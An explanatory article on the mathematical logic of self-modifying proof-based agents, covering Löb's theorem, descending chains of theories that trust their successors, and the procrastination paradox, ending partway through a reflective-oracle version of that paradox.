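# Endless chains of theories that trust their successors, and the procrastination paradox

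## Why would an agent need an endless chain of theories?

A descending chain of theories is an infinite sequence T_0, T_1, T_2, ... of mathematical theories in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed such chains, which they call waterfalls, in 2013 while studying agents that rewrite themselves or build other agents. They wanted an agent that acts only on mathematical proof to be able to approve a successor, and that successor to be able to approve another, without limit.

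Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" when it approves and builds a successor with much the same design and the same goal, and that successor can do the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as a matter of trust. The agent wants to be sure that its future selves will help with its goals, and to such an agent a future self is just another part of the environment. Explaining why this trust is hard to achieve takes a little logic.

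### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory here is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with rules for deriving further formulas. A program can recognise the axioms and check each step, so it can check whether a finite list of formulas is a proof. The base theory throughout is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers. ("First-order" means that "for all" ranges only over numbers, not over sets of numbers.) PA has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x). The axiom for φ is that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Telling whether a given sentence is an induction axiom is still a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

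PA is about numbers, but logicians can use it to reason about proofs because Kurt Gödel gave every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a code number. "The number n encodes a proof of φ in T" is then a checkable relation between numbers that one can express in the language of PA. Let Prov_T(φ) stand for the arithmetical sentence "some number n encodes a proof of φ in T". This sentence differs from the fact that T proves φ. When T does prove φ, PA proves Prov_T(φ), because one can exhibit the proof's code number and check it. Self-modifying agents run into trouble with the reverse step, inferring φ from Prov_T(φ).

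Logicians classify arithmetical statements by the quantifiers in front of a part P that a computation can check. A Π1 statement has the form "for all n, P(n)". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 statement, and so is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA". A Σ1 statement has the form "for some n, P(n)". Prov_T(φ) is one, and so is "the agent presses the button at some time step", provided the agent and its surroundings together form a program that could be run. A Σ2 statement has the form "for some n, for all k, P(n,k)". An example is "there is a last pair of twin primes", meaning that for some n, there is no k above n for which k and k + 2 are both prime. A true Σ1 statement always has a proof in PA, which can simply give the right n and carry out the computation, but a true Π1 statement may have no proof in PA.

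A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every formula, including false ones. But a consistent theory can be unsound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, it does not prove "PA is consistent", and adding "PA is inconsistent" to it as an axiom creates no contradiction. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes the resulting theory as an exercise. The theory is consistent but unsound, because its new axiom, that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, is false.

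The theory "PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent" is itself consistent because it has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the ordinary natural numbers. A nonstandard model satisfies the same axioms but has extra elements, larger than every ordinary number. In any model of "PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent", the element that encodes the supposed proof of a contradiction is one of these extras. PA proves of each ordinary number that it does not encode such a proof, but it does not prove the single statement that no number does.

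### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it performs an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G. (In their full version, the proof need only show that b either leads to G or changes nothing important.) This is an unrealistic model of a working machine, as researchers at MIRI conceded. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they defend it as the natural tool for an agent to use when reasoning about the source code of its future version, at least where the agent wants very high confidence.

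Suppose, then, that one of the actions open to the agent is to build a successor. The successor has the same goal and will also act only on proofs, in some theory T′. The agent may build it only if it can prove that doing so leads to G, and the obvious argument runs as follows:

1. The successor's code contains a checker, which lets an action through only on a proof in T′ that the action leads to G.
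2. So, for every action b, if the successor performs b, then Prov_T′("b leads to G").
3. For every action b, if Prov_T′("b leads to G"), then b does lead to G.
4. So whatever the successor does leads to G.

The agent can read 1 off the code, and 2 restates it. But 3 is part of the soundness schema for T′, rather than a fact about code. This schema, which logicians call a reflection principle, contains the axiom "if T′ proves φ, then φ" for each formula φ. A whole schema is needed because no formula of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic, so no single sentence can express that all theorems of T′ are true. Saying that T "trusts" T′ means only that T proves this schema, in full or for a stated class of formulas.

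The agent could do without 3 if it could work out exactly what its successor will do, because it could then judge those actions directly and never mention T′. But a successor is worth building because it is cleverer than its builder, or will meet situations that its builder has not thought through. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) also argues, independently of any particular design, that the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the second might make, not just one it has seen. Weaver also considers forbidding the second agent to act and keeping it as a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent then checks each proof and needs no general trust. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting parts of its source code off limits. This arrangement is workable, but the successor no longer acts for itself, which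 was the point of building it.

The gap remains when the agent is uncertain about the world. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent has a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for each observation, and an untrusted program, the suggester, which may propose a better action. Each proposal must come with a proof in T that its expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) is at least that of the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. To trust a successor of the same design, the agent must show that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback policy. This is trivial if the successor takes its default action. Otherwise, the successor has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good, and the agent is back at step 3. An action in this model also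 sets the agent's internal state for the next time step, so even keeping its code unchanged is a choice of successor and needs the same justification.

### Löb's theorem

The natural choice for the successor's theory is T itself. The agent has relied on T for every decision so far, and it would seem strange if it could not rely on T for one more. For step 3, T would have to prove its own soundness schema, or enough of it. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this cannot work. His theorem applies to any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can recognise:

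If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves every conditional with A as its conclusion. So T proves exactly those instances of its own soundness whose conclusions it proves anyway.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first half, so there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is S itself. So S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. This argument, known as Curry's paradox, can't be carried out in arithmetic, because arithmetic has no formula for truth. It does have a formula for provability, and Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The step from "A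 is provable" to A, which would be automatic for truth, comes from the theorem's hypothesis.

The proof uses three facts about Prov_T, written Prov for short. (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). (b) T proves that if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ). (c) T proves that if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)). The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, a standard construction that yields a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (Prov(S) → A). Now suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A.

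1. By the choice of S, T proves S → (Prov(S) → A).
2. Applying (a) once and (b) twice, T proves Prov(S) → (Prov(Prov(S)) → Prov(A)).
3. By (c), T proves Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S)), and hence Prov(S) → Prov(A).
4. With the supposition, T proves Prov(S) → A.
5. But Prov(S) → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and by (a) it proves Prov(S).
6. From 4 and 5, T proves A.

Now take A to be "0 = 1". If T proves its whole soundness schema, then it proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own soundness schema. (Gödel's second theorem drops out along the way, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is just a roundabout way of asserting that T is consistent.)

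The agent needs only the instances of the schema about actions and the goal, but Löb's theorem applies to each instance separately. T proves "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G" only when T already proves that b leads to G. An agent could therefore complete step 3 for its own theory only if it had already proved that every action open to the successor, however foolish, achieves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares similarly conclude that, in their model, T would have to prove that the successor's fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies. Giving the successor a stronger theory T′ does not help. If T′ contains all the axioms of T, and T proves that it does, then trusting T′ would also mean trusting T, because any proof in T is also a proof in T′.

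This is the Löbian obstacle. It blocks the general argument for approving a successor, which doesn't require predicting the successor's behaviour. A proof-based agent may still be able to approve a simple successor by working out its behaviour in full. Some caution is unavoidable in any automatic test of self-updates, because, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved, no program that always halts can approve all and only the updates that improve an agent. The Löbian case is more frustrating because the agent rejects a successor just like itself, even though designers who believe that T is sound can see that the successor is safe.

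### A stack that runs out

Since a theory can trust neither itself nor any theory it can prove is stronger, the simplest remedy is for an agent to give its successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be PA, let T_1 be T_0 together with the soundness schema for T_0, let T_2 be T_1 together with the soundness schema for T_1, and so on. If PA is sound, the axioms added to make T_1 are true, so T_1 is also sound, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, instead of PA. They note that every theory in their stack is consistent if one assumes ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set that set theorists commonly assume exists when they want to show that ZFC is consistent.

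An agent that uses T_7 can now complete step 3 for a successor that uses T_6, because the soundness schema for T_6 is among the axioms of T_7. The successor can do the same for an agent that uses T_5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T_0, which trusts no theory in the stack, so it can't use this argument to justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this "particularly satisfactory", though they thought it might point towards something better.

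A designer could start at T_n for some n larger than the number of rewrites that will ever take place, and in practice the agents would never reach the limit. The scheme would still have two flaws. First, the limit corresponds to no real danger, because the last agent is as safe as the first and differs only in having run out of axioms for trusting a successor. Second, each agent is mathematically weaker than its builder, which is awkward in a theory of self-improvement. T_1 proves that T_0 is consistent and T_0 does not, so a later agent may fail to find a proof for an action that its ancestor could have justified.

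The stack continues above all the finite levels, so one might try to start there. Let T_ω be the theory that has all the axioms of T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position that comes after every finite one. A program can still recognise the axioms of T_ω, so one can add its soundness schema to get T_(ω+1), and continue in the same way. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same kind of ascent for set theory, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas. That ascent continues through the ordinals up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, beyond which the language can no longer describe the combined theory.

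T_ω trusts every T_n with finite n, but an agent that uses T_ω has to give its successor one particular theory. If it chooses T_1000000, at most one million further rewrites can follow. Starting higher only postpones this choice. An agent at T_(ω+5) can go down five steps to T_ω, but then it too must choose a theory with a finite index. Ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every strictly descending sequence of them is finite. So as long as each agent has to give its successor a theory with a smaller index, no starting point allows an unlimited line of successors.

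### Numbering the theories the other way

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed reversing the numbering of the stack, which had rested on T_0, so that T_0 trusts T_1 and in general T_n trusts T_(n+1). An agent that uses T_0 builds a successor that uses T_1, which builds one that uses T_2. The index goes up with every rewrite, and because there is no largest natural number, there is always a next theory to trust.

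If such theories existed, they would remove both defects of the stack. No agent would be the last one able to justify a rewrite. Successive agents also would not have to grow weaker as they do on the stack, because every theory would have the same form, PA together with trust in the next theory. Every agent would therefore keep at least PA. And no theory would have an axiom asserting its own soundness, which Löb's theorem forbids.

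## Can an endless chain of trusting theories be consistent?

The most direct way to define such a chain is to let T_n, for every n, be PA together with the soundness schema for T_(n+1). This definition is legitimate even though each theory refers to the next and none comes last. The diagonal lemma, which supplied the self-referring sentence in Löb's proof, also supplies a single formula "a is an axiom of T_n" that refers to itself in the required way. So the chain exists, but every theory in it is inconsistent.

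### Why the plain chain collapses

This chain is inconsistent because its theories all have the same form. Each axiom used in a T_0 proof comes from PA or from the soundness schema for T_1. Adding 1 to every theory's index turns the proof into a T_1 proof, with axioms from PA or from the soundness schema for T_2. A T_0 proof of "0 = 1" would therefore become a T_1 proof of "0 = 1". PA can formalise this reasoning, so T_0 proves that if T_1 is consistent, then T_0 is too. T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, because it trusts T_1. So T_0 proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

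The renumbering needs some care, because adding 1 to an index can spoil a true statement about that index. (PA proves that 1 is odd, but not that 2 is odd.) Another version of the argument avoids this difficulty. Let D be the sentence "for some n, T_n is consistent", and reason in PA with D as an extra axiom:

1. By D, there is an n for which T_n is consistent.
2. T_n trusts T_(n+1), so T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. So T_n proves D.
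3. T_n also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + D proves. Since T_n is consistent, so is PA + D.

So PA + D proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that D is false, or in other words that every T_n is inconsistent. If PA is sound, every T_n really is inconsistent.

Step 2 works because PA proves the general statement that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, record a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay that PA does not prove this statement about any sequence of consistent theories extending PA that a program can list. So in a consistent chain, each theory must prove the next one consistent without PA proving that they all do.

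A second proof that the plain chain collapses came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Will Sawin did the work, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, and Stiennon wrote it up in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*. The proof treats the definition as an equation whose unknown is a sequence of theories. A sequence U_0, U_1, U_2, ... solves the equation if PA proves that, for every n, U_n has the same theorems as PA plus the soundness schema for U_(n+1). Sawin and Fallenstein proved that any two solutions have the same theorems at every index.

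Their proof uses Löb's theorem. Let U and V be two solutions, and let E be the sentence "for every n, U_n and V_n have the same theorems". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E if it proves "if PA proves E, then E". So suppose PA proves E. Each U_n contains PA, so it also proves E. Within U_n, "provable in U_(n+1)" and "provable in V_(n+1)" are then interchangeable, so U_n proves every axiom of V_n. By the same argument, V_n proves every axiom of U_n. Therefore U_n and V_n have the same theorems for every n, so E holds.

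Let every U_n be the theory whose only axiom is a contradiction. It proves every formula φ, and PA proves that it does. So PA plus the soundness schema for U_(n+1) also proves every φ, and the equation holds. Since all solutions have the same theorems, every solution is inconsistent. This result is slightly stronger than the renumbering argument, because it also shows that no other way of coding the same definition gives a consistent chain. Stiennon also derives Gödel's second theorem from the uniqueness result. A theory that proves its own consistency solves an equation with "this theory is consistent" on the right-hand side. The inconsistent theory solves that equation too, so by uniqueness the original theory must be inconsistent.

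### Herreshoff's guard

Herreshoff's repair makes each theory's trust conditional. For every formula φ, T_n now has the axiom

if ψ(n), then: if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

Here ψ(n) is the guard condition "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. (If φ contains a variable x, the axiom covers every number x at once. The agent needs this, because it has to vouch for every action b that its successor might take. Logicians call the schema in this form uniform reflection.)

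If ZF is consistent, the guard makes no practical difference for any particular number. For example, PA proves ψ(5) by a finite check that 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. T_5 therefore proves the full soundness schema for T_6 unconditionally, so an agent that uses T_5 can approve a successor that uses T_6. The same holds at every other index.

But PA does not prove "for all n, ψ(n)". That statement means that ZF is consistent, which even ZF, a much stronger theory than PA, cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. This blocks the argument from D. Step 1 gives some n for which T_n is consistent, and step 2 needs T_n to trust T_(n+1), which now requires ψ(n). PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but the argument does not determine which number n is. In a nonstandard model, n could be one of the extra elements, where ψ may fail.

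The second proof of collapse also fails, because the inconsistent theory no longer solves the equation. To show that it did, PA would have to prove that every ψ(n) has a proof in PA. PA could then prove that if PA is consistent, so is ZF. Since ZF proves that PA is consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency.

For a simple example of the guarded chain, let ψ(n) be "n is less than 3" instead. PA proves that ψ(3) is false, so the extra axioms of T_3 hold trivially and T_3 is just PA. T_2 is then PA plus trust in PA, T_1 is PA plus trust in T_2, and T_0 is PA plus trust in T_1. So T_0 is PA with three layers of trust. This is the finite stack again, numbered from the top, and all its theories are sound if PA is.

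In the toy case, PA proves where the chain stops. With Herreshoff's guard, the chain stops at the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, if one exists. If ZF is consistent, no such number exists and the chain never stops, but PA does not prove that it never stops.

### Why the guarded chain is consistent

The known arguments for a contradiction fail, but others might succeed, so the chain still needs a consistency proof. The discussion under *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, credits the shortest one to Jacob Hilton. It begins by supposing that ZF is inconsistent, which almost nobody believes.

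1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the smallest.
2. PA proves ψ(0), ..., ψ(n−1) by checking each number, and it also proves that ψ(n) is false. So T_n is PA, and T_0 is PA with n layers of trust.
3. ZF proves that every such finite stack is consistent. Unlike PA, ZF can define truth for arithmetic, so it can prove that the axioms of PA are true and that each new layer adds only truths. So T_0 is consistent.
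4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof in ZF that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent. Turned round, ZF proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.
5. Now step outside ZF, and suppose that T_0 really is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in T_0. This is a true Σ1 statement, so ZF proves it. With step 4, ZF proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent.

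So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is consistent, and then T_1 is too. If T_1 were inconsistent, T_0 would prove that it is, by exhibiting the contradiction. But T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, so T_0 would be inconsistent. The same argument shows that T_2 is consistent, and so on for every later theory.

The proof uses the finite case only to show that ZF proves a connection between the two consistency statements, and the rest follows from Gödel's theorem. It never concludes that the chain is finite. The discussion under *Waterfall Truth Predicates* adds that one can carry out the whole argument, including step 5, within set theory. Set theory then proves that T_0 is consistent both if set theory is consistent and if it is not, so it proves outright that T_0 is consistent. Assuming set theory is consistent, it does not prove that the chain is endless, because that would require every ψ(n)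 to hold.

In their own proof, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for the first false line in a proof. The idea can be explained using models. If ZF is consistent, so is ZF plus the claim that ZF is inconsistent, and this theory has a model M. M's natural numbers form a nonstandard model of PA, whose extra elements include a smallest c for which ψ(c) fails. In M, T_c is therefore just PA, and all its theorems are true of M's natural numbers.

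We can now show, going down from c one index at a time, that all theorems of each theory are true of M's numbers. If this holds for T_(k+1), it also holds for T_k. The axioms of T_k are the axioms of PA, which are true of M's numbers, and the trust axioms. A trust axiom is false only if T_(k+1) proves some false φ, which we have assumed it does not. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so all theorems of T_k are true of M's numbers too. Because M is a model of set theory, this induction works inside M and reaches T_0, even though c is larger than every ordinary number. Since "0 = 1" is not true of M's numbers, T_0 does not prove it and is therefore consistent.

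In this form the proof assumes that ZF is consistent, as Hilton's does. But it also shows that the theories describe a number line on which the chain ends at a point beyond every ordinary number. The theories prove some statements that are false of the ordinary numbers.

The assumption about ZF may seem strong for theories only about numbers, but it comes from the choice of guard. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein applies Hilton's method to a related chain and remarks that the guard can refer to proofs in T_0 instead of proofs in ZF. The same change works here. Let ψ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T_0", which again takes a self-referring definition. If T_0 were inconsistent, there would be a smallest n for which ψ(n) fails, and T_0 would be a stack of n layers over PA, so some finite stack would be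 inconsistent. Therefore, if all the finite stacks are consistent, the endless chain is consistent too, and proving this requires neither set theory nor Gödel's theorem.

The method may also extend beyond provability. Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so logicians usually build a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the ones below. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses the order, so that each truth predicate applies to sentences that mention only predicates with a higher index. The post argues, without checking every detail, that the unguarded version contains the plain chain of theories and is therefore inconsistent. Hilton's argument seems to work for the guarded version. The discussion leaves open the technical question of how to express that a sentence mentions only higher predicates when it can also quantify over the indices.

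### Visser's chain of 1988

Logicians had a chain of nearly this form twenty-five years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's MIRI paper. It appears in Albert Visser's *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, a Utrecht preprint dated April 1988. As Łełyk and Walsh present the result, Visser defined a sequence of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list, with each theory proving uniform reflection for the next. They also note that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, meaning that the theories prove false Σ1 statements.

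Łełyk and Walsh reprove the theorem with a much weaker base theory than PA, using the diagonal lemma where Visser used the recursion theorem, a result about programs that refer to their own code. Their guard on T_n is that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If the guard holds, T_n has the reflection schema for T_(n+1). Otherwise, T_n is just the base theory. Once this guard fails, it fails for every larger n, whereas Herreshoff's guard could fail at one number and hold again at the next. This difference doesn't affect T_0, because the chain of reflection starting from T_0 stops at the first failure. Their consistency proof is essentially the one credited to Hilton.

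Visser wanted a case study of ungrounded statements about provability and was not concerned with machines. Ascending stacks, which logicians had studied much more, develop by repeated reflection on what one already accepts. Descending stacks, in Visser's words, "rest on presumption", because T_0 includes reflection for T_1, T_1 includes it for T_2, and none of these statements rests on anything established earlier. For an agent, this means that its reasons for trusting its successor never reach a theory that it trusts for some other reason. The evidence that the chain is consistent comes from the proofs above, which concern the chain as a whole.

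### What the agents gain

On the finite stack, trust ends at PA. On the guarded chain, an agent that uses T_1000000 is in the same position as one that uses T_0. In both cases, the agent's theory contains PA and trusts the next theory, which also contains PA, so the designer does not have to guess how many rewrites there will be.

The chain still has the stack's second defect, that each agent is mathematically weaker than its builder. If T_(n+1) proves φ, then T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves φ, and because T_n trusts T_(n+1), it proves φ too. So T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves. It also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, a fact that T_(n+1), being consistent, does not prove.

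Despite these losses, the theories never become weaker than a fixed minimum, which is stronger than PA. Every T_n trusts T_(n+1), which contains PA, so every T_n trusts PA. Since T_(n+1) trusts PA too, T_n also trusts the theory "PA plus trust in PA". Repeating this step shows that every theory in the chain contains every finite stack over PA. An agent anywhere in the chain can therefore approve a successor that uses PA with a million layers of trust, or one that uses the next theory in the chain and can go on building successors without limit.

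## Why do agents on such a chain put off their goal forever?

An agent on the guarded chain can always hand its work to a successor it trusts. If the work has no deadline, every agent can do this, and then nobody does the work. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a button.

Agents A_0, A_1, A_2, ... act one after another, and A_n uses the theory T_n. They all want one of them to press a button, no matter when. Each agent looks for a proof in its own theory that a later agent will press it. If there is such a proof, the agent leaves the button alone and hands over to the next agent. Otherwise it presses the button itself. The rule seems sensible because an agent that doesn't care about timing loses nothing by leaving the job to a later agent that is certain to do it.

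A_n can now reason as follows, using only T_n:

1. A_(n+1) will either press the button or leave it.
2. If A_(n+1) presses it, then an agent after A_n presses it.
3. If A_(n+1) leaves it, then A_(n+1) has found a proof in T_(n+1) that some agent after A_(n+1) presses it.
4. Whatever T_(n+1) proves is true.
5. So if A_(n+1) leaves the button, an agent after A_(n+1) presses it.
6. Either way, an agent after A_n presses the button.

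A_n has found its proof, so it doesn't press the button. The same argument holds for every n, so every agent leaves the button to a later one and no agent ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares named after the person who is always planning to do some work later.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the agents' code, and steps 5 and 6 are simple logic. Only step 4 depends on trust. Since the conclusion is false, step 4 must be the one that fails.

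### Full trust makes every theory unsound

Yudkowsky wrote up the formal result in a short note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists among the reports from that December's workshop. The theorem is due to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an endless chain contains PA, and each T_n proves the full soundness schema for T_(n+1), then every T_n has only nonstandard models. The ordinary natural numbers therefore do not satisfy any theory in the chain, so every theory in it is unsound.

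The proof below is a reconstruction that translates the button story into arithmetic. Let Press(n) stand for "A_n presses the button", and let Later(n) stand for "Press(k) holds for some k greater than n". Under the agents' rule, A_n presses exactly when T_n does not prove Later(n). This definition of Press is circular, but the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for which PA proves the rule. Now take any ordinary number n.

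1. By the rule, T_n proves that if Press(n+1) is false, then T_(n+1) proves Later(n+1).
2. T_n trusts T_(n+1), so it proves that if T_(n+1) proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1).
3. Later(n) follows from Press(n+1), and it also follows from Later(n+1). So T_n proves Later(n).
4. By the rule, Press(n) is therefore false. This holds for every ordinary n, so no agent presses.
5. Later(n) is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, although T_n proves it. Every model of T_n must satisfy Later(n), so the standard model is not a model of T_n.

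The proof uses only one instance of the soundness schema in each theory, the instance for Later(n+1). Press(k) means that no number encodes a certain proof, which makes it a Π1 statement, so Later(n) is a Σ2 statement.

A real agent could not search through infinitely many proofs before deciding to press. Suppose instead that each agent searches for a limited time and presses if it finds nothing. The proof in steps 1 to 3 is short, so with a long enough limit every agent finds it and defers. A finite computation can now check whether a particular agent presses, so "some later agent presses" becomes a Σ1 statement, and it is still false.

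A commenter on Fallenstein's post objected that the theorem also needs to assume that the chain is definable in arithmetic, because the definition of Press uses a formula meaning "T_n proves φ", with n as a variable. Even if each theory has a program that lists its axioms, there may be no formula of arithmetic that describes which program belongs to which n. Fallenstein accepted the correction. As the commenter also recognised, the assumption makes little difference for agents, because a machine that builds successors without limit has to be able to compute which theory comes next.

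The same commenter objected more broadly that a chain is unnecessary, because one can always merge a computable chain of theories into a single theory. Fallenstein replied that T_0 is already that single theory, since it proves everything the later theories prove. But the existence of a stronger theory is no reason to reject a weaker one. If it were, we should reject T_0 too, because T_0 plus the statement that T_0 is consistent is stronger, and nobody should ever use PA. An agent that uses T_0 also has a practical reason to use T_1 for its successor, because it can approve a successor that uses T_1 but not one that uses T_0.

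### What the guarded chain gets wrong

Putting the job off is harmless if the chain has an end. In the toy chain that stops at T_3 (plain PA), A_0, A_1 and A_2 each prove that a later agent will press the button, so they leave it alone. A_3 cannot do the same. To prove that some later agent presses, PA would have to prove that this agent's theory fails to prove something. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would thereby prove that a theory containing PA is consistent, and so that PA itself is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove this unless it is inconsistent. So A_3 presses the button, as the first three agents proved a later agent would.

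The agents on the chain with Herreshoff's guard reason as if they were in the same position, because their theories prove that the chain has an end, even though it has none if ZF is consistent. Let F be the sentence "for some k, ψ(k) fails", and let X be "for every n, T_n proves F". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X if it proves "if PA proves X, then X". So suppose that PA proves X.

1. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves X. In particular, T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves F.
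2. T_n proves that if ψ(n) holds, then whatever T_(n+1) proves is true. So T_n proves that if ψ(n) holds, then F.
3. If ψ(n) fails, then F holds by definition, and T_n proves this too.
4. So T_n proves F. This is true for every n, which is what X asserts.

PA can formalise these steps, so it proves X. Then T_0 proves that T_1 proves F, and since T_0 trusts T_1, T_0 proves F.

Because ψ(k) means that k does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, F means that ZF is inconsistent. It also means that some theory in the chain has no trust axioms, so the argument for approving another successor no longer works there. Both claims are false if ZF is consistent. F is a Σ1 statement, so the guarded chain is wrong about one of the simplest kinds of statement, whether or not anyone builds a button.

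T_0 proves a false statement, "some agent after A_0 presses the button", without contradicting itself. For each natural number k, A_k finds its proof and defers, and T_0 can prove this. So T_0 also proves "A_1 does not press", "A_2 does not press" and so on, each by a separate proof. A contradiction would need all of these separate statements at once, but a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. Logicians call a theory with this defect ω-inconsistent.

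In such a theory, "later" can mean after the turns of all the agents with ordinary numbers, as the nonstandard model M from the consistency proof shows. In M, the chain stops at an element c beyond every ordinary number, so A_c is in the same position as A_3 in the toy chain. Every agent before A_c defers, and A_c presses the button. All the axioms of T_0 are true in M, including the statement that some agent will press. But that statement is true in M only because of A_c, whose turn never comes in the real sequence, where every agent has an ordinary number.

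### The paradox without proofs

Fallenstein and Soares thought this problem extends beyond formal proof, because the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. They give a version in which the agent keeps the same theory. Pressing the button has a value of 1, and waiting has the value of whatever the agent's unchanged code achieves at the next step. If the agent could trust its own theory, it could prove that waiting is as good as pressing. But if it always waits, the definition only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, so nothing in the definition makes that value 1.

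They also point to Paul Christiano's system, which uses probabilities instead of proofs and suffers from almost the same paradox. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post, presents the system as a new approach to building successors that trust as much mathematics as their builders. Christiano's logic assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities. If it gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between a and b. The interval from a to b can be as narrow as we like but must have some width, and this allowance for error lets the logic avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

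One can rebuild the button argument from this property. Let all the agents use the same probabilities, and let A_n press exactly when Later(n) has probability below 1. Suppose Later(n) has probability below 1 for some n. Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so Later(n+1) also has probability below 1. The logic assigns probability 1 to this fact, and therefore to A_(n+1) pressing. But then Later(n) has probability 1, which contradicts the supposition. So Later(n) has probability 1 for every n, and by their rule the agents never press.

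Jessica Taylor found a version with reflective oracles, a simpler construction derived from Christiano's logic. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) defines an oracle that takes a machine M, which may consult the oracle, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether M's probability of returning 1 is above p. If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, "yes" means that the probability is at least p, and "no" means that it is at most p. When the probability is exactly p, both answers are correct and the oracle may choose between them at random.

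The oracle's random choice makes self-reference safe. A machine might ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct, but the oracle can answer each way half the time, and the machine then returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half. *Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle of this kind exists for all machines at once. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), such an oracle can even be limit computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour, though the program need not be able to compute how close each guess is.

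In Taylor's version, machine A_i returns 1 if the i-th agent presses the button, and machine B_i is meant to return 1 if that agent or any later one does. B_i uses the oracle to return 1 with the same probability as "A_i or B_(i+1) returns 1", so it doesn't have to run through all the agents, which could take forever. The i-th agent must press if B_(i+1) returns 1 with probability below 1, and may press or not if the probability is exactly 1.

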